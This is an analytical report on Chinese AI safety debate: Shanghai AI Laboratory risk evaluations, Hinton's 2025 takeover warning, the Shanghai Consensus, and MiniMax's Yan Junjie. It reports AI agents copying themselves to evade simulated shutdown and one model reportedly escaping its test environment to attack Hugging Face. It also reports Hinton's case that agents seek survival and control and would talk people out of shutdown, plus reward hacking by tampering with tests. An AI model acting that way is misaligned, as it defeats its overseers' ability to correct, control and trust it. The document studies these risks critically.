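| Cyberattacks | No model past the yellow line | No model completed an attack through several linked machines |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly yellow | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models are more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with 1 to 5 percent bad examples can make a model broadly dishonest |
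| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Agents pick up unsafe shortcuts and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Some older models escaped a simulated shutdown |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No new tests |

The labels can be misleading. In 2025 the laboratory tested for "uncontrolled AI research" by checking whether a model pretended to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A good result on that test provides little evidence about whether the model could do AI research without supervision.

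The cyber tests show the method in most detail. In one, each model attempted 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a computer with hacking tools and could submit up to three answers per challenge. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, 25 percent, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22.5 percent. The smallest models, from Meta and Alibaba, solved none. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 17.5 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 5 percent without it. But most of the challenges that any model solved were easy ones, which the fastest human team had finished in under 11 minutes.

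A harder test used 15 scenarios built around real software flaws. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.417 out of 1. A few models got past a misconfigured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one.

The laboratory then plotted capability against safety, as in Zhou's original graph, and found that stronger models were less safe. That result is partly built into the arithmetic. In the competition test, the safety score is

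safety = 1 − share of challenges solved

so DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.75 and the smallest Llama model, which solved nothing, scores a perfect 1. Every gain in hacking skill counts as a loss of safety. The instructions told the model that it was a skilled security professional taking part in a competition, so it had no good reason to refuse. A model that would reject a real criminal's request therefore gets the same score as one that would help. No developer could climb the 45-degree line on this graph, however good its safeguards. The biological and chemical tests are fairer in this respect, because they also measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

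The capability axis has a different weakness. The laboratory rescales each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On one mathematics competition, scores ranged from 6.7 to 86.7, and Qwen-3-32b scored 76.7, which rescales to 0.875. If the laboratory had added a model that scored 100, the same result would have rescaled to 0.75. A model can therefore move left on the graph just because someone else has released a better one. The graph still works for comparing models tested together, but it can't be used to check whether safety has kept pace over several years.

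The self-replication tests are more encouraging for Zhou's idea. The laboratory put agents in charge of keeping an online service running under heavy demand and watched whether they copied themselves without being told to. Larger models from the same family copied themselves more often. But some highly capable models stayed within their limits, while others of similar ability multiplied out of control. If capability alone does not determine how a model behaves, developers have some room to improve capability and safety together.

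### The 2026 update

Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several from Chinese companies. They expanded the harder cyber test to 32 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335. The older Claude had scored 0.417, but the scenarios and their weights had changed, so the lower score does not show that the newer model is less dangerous. The results are also inconsistent, because according to the text no model got past any of the firewalls, while the table of scores shows that three models beat one firewall out of three.

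The authors concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous cyberattacks remained low for now, but it soon rose. Graylin and colleagues note that an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment that summer and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

In a new self-replication test, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service. The best response was to set up a separate copy elsewhere, and one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70 percent of attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 20 percent but made far more surplus copies than any other model. Liu and colleagues call this survival behaviour, but the agents had instructions to keep the service available and take "appropriate measures" if copies disappeared. The test therefore shows that some models can escape a shutdown, but not that they would try to without such instructions. The test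 used the 2025 models rather than the 13 new ones.

The update adds possible remedies, with mixed results. Training two Alibaba models to resist manipulation reduced the shifts in their opinions by 49 and 62 percent. Reminding agents to treat outside code as unsafe is easy but unreliable. It cut the success rate of malicious code attacks from 95 to 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88 to 83 percent for a ByteDance model.

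The update's summary table omits the zone ratings used in the 2025 version, and its conclusion describes current risks only as "manageable", so readers cannot easily tell whether newer models have crossed a yellow line. The update also has no new tests for biological and chemical weapons, the area where the laboratory had been least able to rule out danger.

### Official interest and Zhou's 2026 talk

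The law suited officials because it turned a familiar slogan into a picture. In 2025 Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, described the city's policy as "coordinating development with safety". At that year's safety plenary Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre under the state planning commission, cited the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. His praise gave the law some official standing but did not oblige any company to follow it.

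Wang Yingchun, a laboratory researcher, later wrote a commentary on the September 2025 *anquan* framework for the internet regulator's website. China Daily reports that he called the framework a "major leap" because its main aim was now to keep technology under human control, rather than just prevent risks. He included humanity's long-term survival among the things it protects. The regulator was evidently willing to publish such concerns, though the words were Wang's.

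The framework also recommends a national system for assessing AI safety. The laboratory is an obvious candidate to help run it and stands to gain if the government builds one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and everywhere else.

At the 2026 conference, Zhou talked more about engineering tests than about principles or regulation. Graylin and colleagues describe a single process that tests a model's abilities, safety, tool use and behaviour as an agent throughout its life. Much of this relies on OpenCompass, a collection of hundreds of tests that the laboratory had also used for its evaluation of the 18 models. Continuous testing suits agents better than a single check before release, because an agent can gain new tools and memories after people start using it.

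### A developer that tests its rivals

The laboratory develops the InternLM family of open-weight language models and has some commercial business, so it has an interest in how its competitors score. But its experience as a developer also makes it a better tester. Graylin and colleagues argue that a thorough evaluation requires access to a model's internal workings and to saved versions from its training, as well as people who can interpret them.

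The laboratory rarely had that kind of access to its rivals' models. In 2025 it accessed every closed model through the developer's ordinary online service, as a paying customer might. This let it see how a model responds to prompts, but not look inside the model or test a version without safeguards. The laboratory has no known legal power to demand more access.

This matters less for open-weight models, which the laboratory can download without permission. All eight Chinese models in the 2025 tests were open-weight. The laboratory still used outside services to run the two from DeepSeek, which were too large for most laboratories' spare equipment; its own setup for the tests had eight Nvidia A100 chips. The more serious problem is that a red rating comes too late once the weights are public. The laboratory would need access before release, and for that it depends entirely on the developer's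 goodwill.

Neither round of tests included any of the laboratory's own models. The laboratory therefore avoided grading itself, but it also left out SafeWork-R1, the model it presents as an example of built-in safety. It has published a toolkit with more than 25 sets of safety tests, which an independent group could run on SafeWork-R1 and its competitors without new legislation.

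## Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 warning, the Shanghai Consensus and the response

Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law assumes that developers know how to make AI safer as they make it more capable. Geoffrey Hinton, the first keynote speaker at the 2025 main forum on 26 July, doubted that anyone yet knows how to do this for machines cleverer than people. Hinton, then 77, had won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to Jin and Qian's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (2025).

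This was apparently Hinton's first visit to China, but he gave his usual talk. He had given a lecture with the same title, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", on 2 June, as the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* records. He had also called for international institutes to work on benevolent AI in Geneva two weeks before Shanghai, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

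### From shared knowledge to a takeover

Hinton began by addressing the objection that language models only predict the next word and understand nothing. In the English version of the speech published by Geopolitechs (2025), he traced today's models back to a tiny one he built in 1985, which gave each word a set of features and used them to predict the next word. He compared words to Lego bricks that change shape to fit their neighbours, and concluded that people and language models understand language in nearly the same way. The rest of his argument doesn't strictly depend on this conclusion, since a machine could outwit people without understanding them the way people understand each other.

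He then explained why digital minds have an advantage. A brain's knowledge is stored in connections that suit only that brain, so one person can pass it to another only by talking or writing. Hinton put the information in a sentence at about 100 bits, and the most a listener can take in at about 100 bits a second. Identical copies of a digital model can do much better. If *n* copies start from the same parameters and each learns from different material, their developers can replace each parameter with its average across the copies:

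w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Every copy then has some of what all the others learned. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 trillion bits. At 100 bits a second, a person would need about 500 years to receive that much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the information in the parameters is redundant and a listener can get more from a sentence by drawing on what he already knows. Averaging also works well only while the copies remain similar. But even a much smaller gap would leave digital systems far ahead.

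Digital copies must behave identically, which requires running transistors at high power, while a brain needs only about 30 watts. But the knowledge outlasts the machine, because anyone who has kept the parameters can load them onto new hardware.

Hinton expected AI to overtake human intelligence. Fast sharing makes this more plausible but does not prove it, because a system could know far more than any person and still plan badly. In June 2026 he still expected AI to become much smarter than people soon, according to Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026).

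Hinton argues that the danger comes from ordinary assignments. An agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay running. It also has a reason to gain more control, because control makes most tasks easier. Nobody has to program in a desire for survival or power. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's later shutdown test gives this some support, but the models' behavior varied widely, so the tendency is not equally strong in every system with a goal.

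Hinton thought such a system would talk people out of switching it off. Jin and Qian report that he compared those people to three-year-olds, whom adults can manipulate very easily. Giving control of the switch to people who never talk to the system, or to an automatic rule, would make persuasion harder. But a hospital or a power company that depended on the system would still have strong reasons of its own to keep it on.

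Finally, Hinton did not believe that any country would give AI up. One that did would lose the benefits while its rivals kept theirs.

### The tiger cub and the safety institutes

Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub, which is a charming pet but will grow up able to kill its owner. The owner can either get rid of the tiger or train it never to attack. He argued that since nobody will get rid of AI, training is the only option. A few weeks later Fortune (2025) quoted his advice to worry "unless you can be very sure" that the grown animal won't want to kill you.

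The tiger comparison overstates the danger because developers shape a model's behaviour from the start, whereas a tiger's instincts come from evolution. It also understates the danger, because a tiger never becomes smarter than its owner and cannot hide its intentions during training to pass a test.

Hinton had no method for training AI not to want to take control from people. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025) reports that he proposed that countries look for one through an international community of national AI safety institutes and research networks. Each country could do the research on its own systems and share the results with everyone. In an earlier speech, he had suggested that at least a third of computing resources should go towards keeping AI aligned with human intentions, the same share that the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported in Shanghai in 2024.

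China already had a candidate for such a network, CnAISDA. At the safety plenary that afternoon, Huo Fupeng said its member institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI notes that no official had publicly confirmed this before.

### Whether states would cooperate against a takeover

The proposal depends on states having a common interest in preventing an AI takeover. Hinton told Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, that a country that found a good way to prevent one would be very happy to share it, because it would not want AI to take over anywhere. He was less hopeful about dangerous uses of AI by people, on which he did not expect countries to cooperate at all times, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025).

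Chinese leaders have made statements that fit Hinton's view. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". The memo collects only encouraging statements, so readers cannot tell from it how much weight the leadership gives them. After Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control in 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's forum doubted that he meant a failure of alignment in the sense safety researchers use.

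In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University, describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's warning, but thinks they only appeared to agree. Engineers can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is takeover, unemployment or something else. Governments and companies therefore compete to define the danger in ways that suit them. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes the country's technology companies look indispensable to controlling that risk, while China's talk of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance.

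Dong's argument explains why countries might never agree on what to fear, but even two governments that feared the same thing could fail to act on it. Suppose a country gains 2 points by getting ahead in AI and loses 2 by falling behind. If neither country gets ahead, both score 0 on this count. Suppose also that each country that races slightly raises the chance of a takeover, and that this added risk takes 1 point from both countries. The table shows the result for the first country.

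| | Second country holds back | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 0 | −3 |
| First country races | +1 | −2 |

Each country is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −2, although each would have preferred 0. A shared fear of takeover is therefore not enough to stop a race.

Hinton asked for less than that. If the first country gives its rival a safety method that halves the rival's contribution to the danger, it gains half a point and can keep racing. But if the method also makes the rival's AI more capable, and the first country loses more than a quarter of its 2-point lead as a result, sharing leaves it worse off. Whether his proposal can work depends heavily on how far safety methods can be separated from capability.

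### Whether safety can be shared without capability

Hinton was cautious on this point. China Daily reports that he said the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter.

Developers can share some safety methods without revealing much about how to build a better model. Examples include a set of hostile test questions and a warning to agents to treat outside code as unsafe. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested that warning among other remedies and found that it stopped nearly all attacks on one model but barely helped another. A country could therefore receive such a method in good faith and find that it hardly works on its own systems.

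Training methods that make a model safer are harder to separate from those that make it more capable. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make the models refuse harmful requests, but this training also makes them better at following instructions. Research into a model's internal workings could help developers fix its mistakes as well as detect deception. The methods most likely to give a model good motives are also the closest to the core of its training, which companies have the most reason to keep secret.

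Checking whether a method has worked is a separate problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent testers could check a system without seeing its parameters or the company's trade secrets. Dong expects politics to remain part of the process, because someone still has to choose the red lines and supply the test data. Hinton's claim is most convincing for tests and warnings, which countries could begin sharing now, and least convincing for a method that reliably makes a superintelligent system benevolent, which nobody has.

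### The Shanghai Consensus

Hinton had arrived on 22 July for a private meeting of scientists and policy experts, the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory organised it. The meeting ended on 25 July with a joint statement, usually called the Shanghai Consensus. According to Geopolitechs, reporters expected Hinton at the press conference that evening, but he did not come, and Andrew Yao and other scientists presented the statement.

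The statement's main concern is AI deception. It warns of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. It also asserts that some present systems already have both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts, and describes several examples. Concordia AI notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. However, a propensity is not a settled aim. A test in which a model deceives its developers shows that it can do so under those conditions, but researchers still have to find out how often this would happen in ordinary use.

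IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and Geopolitechs summarise the three requests:

- Developers should give assurances of safety before they release an advanced model. This means testing it themselves, letting outsiders test it, including with simulated attacks, and monitoring it after release. If it passes a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, they should tell the government.
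- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour and on ways to verify that nobody crosses them. An international body would bring national safety authorities together to share information about risks and standardise tests.
- Scientists and developers should invest in systems that are safe by design, so that they no longer depend on adding safeguards after something has gone wrong.

*WAIC 2025*, a summary on the investor site Gelonghui, reports that the statement also calls for developers to be able to switch a model off at any time. Hinton, who signed the statement, expected off switches to fail on systems much cleverer than people, but a switch is still useful for the systems that exist now.

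The first request is the most practical, since a company could begin immediately. The second needs governments to trust one another enough to exchange test results, and the third needs a scientific advance. None of the requests is binding. The same series of meetings had been making similar calls to keep AI under human control since 2023, although a business report credited the Consensus with the first such call worldwide.

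The list has 32 signatories. Besides Hinton and Yao, it includes fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two signatories work at CAICT, and two are researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen took part in the meeting but is not on the list.

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, was the only signatory from a Chinese company that trains large general-purpose models. His signature is notable because StepFun's public case for AGI had focused on scale and multimodal models, with little reported about control. But he signed as an individual, and the Consensus does not oblige StepFun to let outsiders test its models. The table lists the signatories from Chinese companies at each of the first four dialogues, based on the affiliations on IDAIS's page.

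| Dialogue | Signatories from Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng (chief executive of Zhipu), Li Hang (head of research at ByteDance), Tian Tian (chief executive of RealAI), Tian Suning (chairman of AsiaInfo) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie (chief scientist of Zhipu) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |

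Companies therefore gave less support in Shanghai than in Beijing 16 months earlier, even though many of the industry's leaders were about to arrive for the conference. Zhipu and ByteDance may have objected to the text, or may not have sent anyone. After the meeting, the scientists presented the statement to senior officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS does not name the companies or describe their replies.

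### What officials said to Hinton

On 24 July Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, received Hinton, Yao, senior Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and encouraged the experts to work together through the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The guests replied that opportunities come with challenges and that countries must balance progress with safety. During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Long said China attached great importance to both development and safety, and Hinton said AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control".

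Neither official account of these meetings names a specific risk. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he spoke about it in public all week. That seems likely, but Concordia AI's chief executive had signed the Consensus, so the organisation had reason to hope officials heard the message. The accounts are also too general to show whether Chen or Long agreed with him. Official summaries of such meetings usually stick to points that neither side would dispute.

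Other officials had different worries. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology and Long's superior, told a meeting of ministers that technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries were major challenges, which was close to the Action Plan's theme. Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but Concordia AI found little in the summary of his speech that he had not said in 2024.

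A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had called the conference a litmus test of how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The level of engagement was respectable, because a Politburo member received Hinton and the organisers gave safety its own plenary. The commitments were voluntary promises by companies, and no official publicly accepted any of the Consensus's three requests.

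### Chinese scientists and advisers

Of the main-stage speakers, Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April, came closest to Hinton's concern. He divided AI's development into four stages. In the first, people gave machines rules, and in the second they chose which features of the data a machine should learn from. In the third, which Zheng thought was still under way, deep learning systems find the features themselves. He expected a fourth stage of "intent-driven" AI that would perceive the world and plan how to reach the goals people set, which would amount to AGI.

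On one slide, Zheng warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could go beyond what people can forecast or control. In this scenario, each version helps build a better one sooner, leaving people less and less time to check the result. Zheng's argument started from the speed of development rather than from what an agent wants, which had been Hinton's starting point. Zheng added that companies and countries that hurried to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain. This criticism of racing applies to China as much as to the United States.

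Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, called AI a "double-edged sword" at the safety plenary. He warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a danger that even a perfectly obedient model could pose. His warning has some influence with companies because CAICT, a think tank, works on testing and standards. It may eventually test for such misuse, although Yu did not announce any plans to do so.

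Andrew Yao said AGI seemed to be arriving faster than people had expected. His argument for caution came from the theory of computation, the field in which he won the Turing Award. Computer scientists can often prove that a traditional algorithm will do what it should, but they have no comparable guarantee for an AI model, as Jin reports in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025). In the interview, Yao attributed the fear that people might lose control to "several experts" and did not argue for it himself. He thought people everywhere could live better if safety governance worked well, and he recommended Shanghai as a centre for it. On the main stage, he also worried about a few countries and companies holding most of the technology.

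Xu Zongben, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, focused instead on the need for a better theoretical basis for judging whether AI is truly intelligent. His stated reason was that China needed its own body of theory to rise in the field and gain a say in it internationally.

### Company leaders

Yan Junjie of MiniMax, the first company leader to speak after Hinton, predicted that AI would remain in many hands and become affordable. Gelonghui also summarises speeches by Yang Jie, chairman of the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, and Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree. Yang described a "carbon-silicon symbiosis" in which people and AI would work side by side in factories, cities and homes, and he listed AGI and autonomous AI among China Mobile's research aims. Wang said he let AI write much of his code.

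Wang also called for China and the United States to cooperate, but for a different reason. He thought each needed the other's strengths, China's in manufacturing and deploying robots and America's in software and systems integration. None of the three is reported to have answered Hinton's warning. Their prepared keynotes were about their own businesses, and short summaries of them could easily have left out a remark on risk.

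Some Chinese entrepreneurs were blunter in private, telling the American magazine WIRED that scaling up their models and making a profit mattered more to them than existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. These remarks are probably better evidence of a founder's priorities than a keynote, since he has no audience to impress, but they are poor evidence of how common the view is. They also do not show that the entrepreneurs thought Hinton was wrong, because a founder could accept his argument and still believe that his small company's immediate survival had to come first.

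### The press and the exhibition halls

The Chinese press reported Hinton's warning more consistently than it had reported Musk's in 2023. Yicai put the risk of takeover in its headline, and China Daily used his tiger cub analogy. Song and Chen, writing for an electronics trade paper, reported his warning that AGI could escape control and bring disaster. But they described only Zheng's four stages and left out his warning about self-improving AI, which was on a single slide and easy to overlook.

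Some reports focused on something other than the warning. The Shanghai Municipal Government's report on Hinton's conversation with Zhou Bowen at the science plenary mentioned no danger. In the same conversation, Hinton said that chatbots which handle images and sound as well as text are already conscious, and Zhang's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (2025) put this claim in its headline. Hinton was making a point about how people misunderstand words like "conscious". His argument about takeover does not depend on chatbots being conscious, because it requires only that an agent have a goal and be able to plan.

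Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* made cooperation the main story and linked Hinton's appeal to the governance plans China had announced that day. The link is partly fair, since both called for international work on safety, but Hinton's proposal was much narrower and did not require anyone to support the rest of China's programme. Foreign coverage led with Li Qiang and the rivalry with Washington, as in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025).

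Visitors had more practical concerns. In Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025), a columnist who walked through the halls reported overhearing arguments about how agents from hundreds of companies could work together, which models were easiest to build apps on, and whether humanoid robots were tools or companions. Such talk is to be expected at a trade fair, where people come to buy and sell products.

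### Bengio, Russell and Schmidt

The hosts and the press also welcomed the other foreign speakers who talked about risk, but tended to pick out the parts that suited Chinese policy or interested business readers. Yoshua Bengio spoke at length about safety in his keynote. Less than two weeks later, an article from the party journal *Qiushi*, carried by China Daily (2025), cited his view that AI products should be global public goods in arguing for openness and wider access. The IDAIS statement that Bengio had signed in Venice the year before called AI *safety* a global public good. He may well have said both, but treating products as public goods means spreading them, while treating safety as one means sharing research and tests, and sometimes holding a product back.

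Stuart Russell told Yicai that he wanted to end the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to build superintelligent machines first. He said AI has value only if people can trust and control it. Jin's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (2025) reported this prominently, along with warnings that the AI bubble might burst if returns were slow and that AGI could put large numbers of educated workers out of a job.

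Eric Schmidt had the easiest reception. He appeared on the main stage with Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang), who had run AI research at Microsoft. Schmidt praised China's progress and quoted the late American diplomat Henry Kissinger as saying that two sides with common goals can reach agreement. He cited as a precedent the opening of diplomatic relations between China and the United States, which had also started with very little trust. Kissinger had warned about AI in an interview with Shum for the 2021 conference.

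Schmidt wanted the two countries to discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, copy itself or learn automatically, according to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025). These topics are close to the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. He also suggested personnel exchanges and talks on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Shum preferred to begin with joint basic research and regular talks on particular topics, which would require less of either government and might build trust for harder subjects.

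Schmidt also warned that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, while a company can keep more control over a closed one. This was awkward for his hosts because most of China's leading models are open-weight. China Daily printed the warning, but opened its report by saying that open-source models had given AI innovation new vitality. Another report on the opening, by Zhang (2025), described only Schmidt's appeal for dialogue and shared values and his praise for Chinese robotics.

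### After Shanghai

Within weeks of his visit, Hinton was proposing that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts towards her child. This is a more specific aim than training a tiger not to attack, because a mother wants to look after her baby even though she is far more capable. The proposal leaves open how developers would put such an instinct into a machine or check that it was there. In December 2025, Hinton told a Chinese interviewer that misuse by bad actors was the more urgent danger, but that people had found it harder to understand that a smarter AI might not need them at all (Zhao, 2025).

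The scientists' dialogues moved in a similar direction. At the fifth, in London in 2026, Yao, Bengio, Russell and others signed a declaration on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They predicted that people with very little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories asked states to work together against this, although Hinton had singled out dangerous uses as the area where countries would not always cooperate. The two positions can be reconciled because the declaration concerns criminals and other groups outside state control. Governments have reasons to attack each other's computers, but none of them wants criminals to be able to do it. The signatories also wrote that the spread of cyberattacks should serve as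 a warning of later dangers, including loss of control.

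## Yan Junjie's 2025 speech: AGI that belongs to everyone

Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, was the first company leader to speak after Hinton at the 2025 main forum. In a keynote called "Everyone's AI", he argued that AI would keep improving, that no company would monopolise it and that nearly everyone would be able to afford it. He mentioned Hinton only in connection with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. At the time, Yan was one of the first doctoral students in China to work in the field. These details come from MiniMax's English text of the speech (MiniMax, 2025).

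Yan founded the company in Shanghai in 2022 to build models for text, speech and video. He has said he did so partly because of his grandfather, who wanted to write his memoirs but could not type or easily put his memories in order. The AI of the time mostly served businesses and was no help to him. Yan told the story on a British investment podcast, which DoNews' *MiniMax怎样实现AGI* summarised in November 2026.

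### AI that helps to build AI

Yan said that AI supported or generated more than 70 percent of MiniMax's code and 90 percent of its data analysis. He saw this as the start of a loop in which better models help the company build still better ones. Unlike people, he said, AI has no limit on how fast it can learn and work.

The percentages are hard to interpret, because "supported" could mean anything from a finished program to one suggested line. Even if AI wrote 70 percent of the code by itself, research might not go much faster. Suppose a team spends 40 percent of its time on coding and AI removes 70 percent of that work. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

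60 + (40 × 0.3) = 72

so the team is about 1.4 times as fast. To gain much more, it would need AI to take over the other 60 days, which go on things like choosing experiments and working out what the results mean. Yan seemed to accept this later in the speech, when he said that successful research also depends on well-designed experiments, strong teams and brilliant ideas.

He also said that a year earlier developers had relied on people to label data, but models now did the simple labelling while people concentrated on teaching them how to think. MiniMax was getting strong results from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Yan named programming tools, agent systems and games as good places to do this. In programming, a computer can run the model's code against a set of tests and reward it for passing,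 so nobody has to read the code.

TechNode reported that Yan expected such training to speed up generalisation, meaning that skills carry over to new tasks. His argument depends on this because most human work has no set of tests to pass. It is uncertain whether training a model on programming problems would also improve its advice about, for example, a divorce.

Models can also learn *reward hacking*, which means collecting the reward without doing the job, for example by tampering with the tests. Yan did not mention it, but Labenz recounts in *Intelligence with Everyone* (2026) that Olive Song, a researcher at MiniMax, has described a constant battle against it. Her team also systematically varies the training environment so that a model's skills will carry over to other settings, which suggests that MiniMax does not assume models will generalise by themselves.

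Yan presented AI that improves AI only as good news, whereas Zheng Nanning warned at the same session about AI that runs its own training. Yan was describing an earlier stage of much the same process, since MiniMax's engineers were still running the training in 2025.

Yan has since looked forward to AI doing more of that work. In January 2026 he told the state newspaper Global Times that the next breakthrough would be AI that can act as an AI researcher, exploring and learning on its own (杨, *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*). He said that some in the industry expected upheaval in 2027, which the newspaper turned into a flat prediction in a subheading. By November he wanted agents that could set their own goals during long tasks and check their own results. He does not explain in either account how people would supervise such a system.

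His basic forecast, that AI would keep improving, was right. In the speech, he said that MiniMax's video model, Hailuo, had cut the time to make a high-quality animation from as much as two months to a day. By November 2026, according to Yan, the American company fal.ai had adapted a later MiniMax model, H3, to generate five seconds of video in three seconds. Developers were using that speed to run round-the-clock live broadcasts that change the picture in response to viewers' requests.

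### Five dominant models or many

At the 2024 conference, Yan expected only five models to dominate the world market. The Shanghai Municipal Government added, in its report of his remarks, that American companies held only two or three of the top places, leaving room for Chinese developers to take the others. A year later, Yan predicted a "pluralistic" future in which many would share and advance AI.

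The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since five dominant companies are not a monopoly. But a market led by five companies would still leave nearly everyone else as a customer, which is far from what Yan described in 2025. Each forecast also suited MiniMax. As a young company looking for investors, it would benefit if they thought it could be one of the five. It also had much richer rivals, so it would want customers to believe that the richest company would not dominate the market alone.

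Yan said he expected no monopoly because companies align their models to different goals, advanced applications combine several specialised models, and open-source models are quickly catching up with closed ones.

Yan used "alignment" to mean something close to a product's character. His examples of goals were reliability, emotional intelligence, imagination and creativity, which he said reflect the values of the company behind each model. This fits the usual definition of alignment, but safety researchers mostly worry about whether a powerful model will pursue its developers' goals at all, and Yan assumed it would. If they are right to worry, having many companies build different models makes the problem harder, because each company has to solve it for its own model.

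Variety of character is also a rather weak argument against monopoly, because a single company can sell a patient tutor and a witty companion, or give one model both personalities. The argument about combining models has a similar problem, since one company could supply all the models. Even if several companies supply them, the hardest part of a task, such as planning the work, may need the best model available, and its owner could charge a high price for it.

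Open models are the best of his three reasons. If a free model is nearly as good as the leading closed one, the leader cannot charge much more for its own. By December 2025 Yan thought the best Chinese models reached about 95 percent of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost, as he told Lawrence Burns, a fund manager whose firm later invested in MiniMax. MiniMax publishes its own models' weights, and Yan said developers had produced about 300 open models based on H3 within two weeks of its release.

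But he no longer describes the race as confidently as he did in Shanghai. On the podcast, he gave Burns no new percentage and said the last 5 percent might be much harder than the first 95. He also said Chinese and American models had improved at about the same speed over the past three years, which would mean the gap is not closing. He was comparing countries rather than open and closed models, though he said American companies were building closed systems and Chinese companies collaborative ones.

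The market in 2026 looked more like his 2024 forecast. The Decoder judged in February 2026 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic firmly held the US business AI market, although some start-ups there were reportedly switching to cheaper Chinese models. Open models can hold down the leading companies' prices without increasing the number of leading companies. The number of developers was already falling before Yan's 2025 speech. 人民日报 (2025), the Communist Party's People's Daily, reported in early July that year that costs and competition were driving large-model companies out of the business worldwide, and that MiniMax was one of the few start-ups still developing its own foundation models.

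### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Yan said that the cost of running the leading models had fallen tenfold in a year and could do so again in the next year or two, thanks to better computing networks and algorithms. He also said that a chatbot conversation a year earlier might have used a few thousand tokens, while a single interaction with an agent could now use millions. By his figures, moving a task from a chatbot to an agent makes it much more expensive, even after the tenfold drop in cost.

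The cost of a task is

cost = number of tokens × price per token

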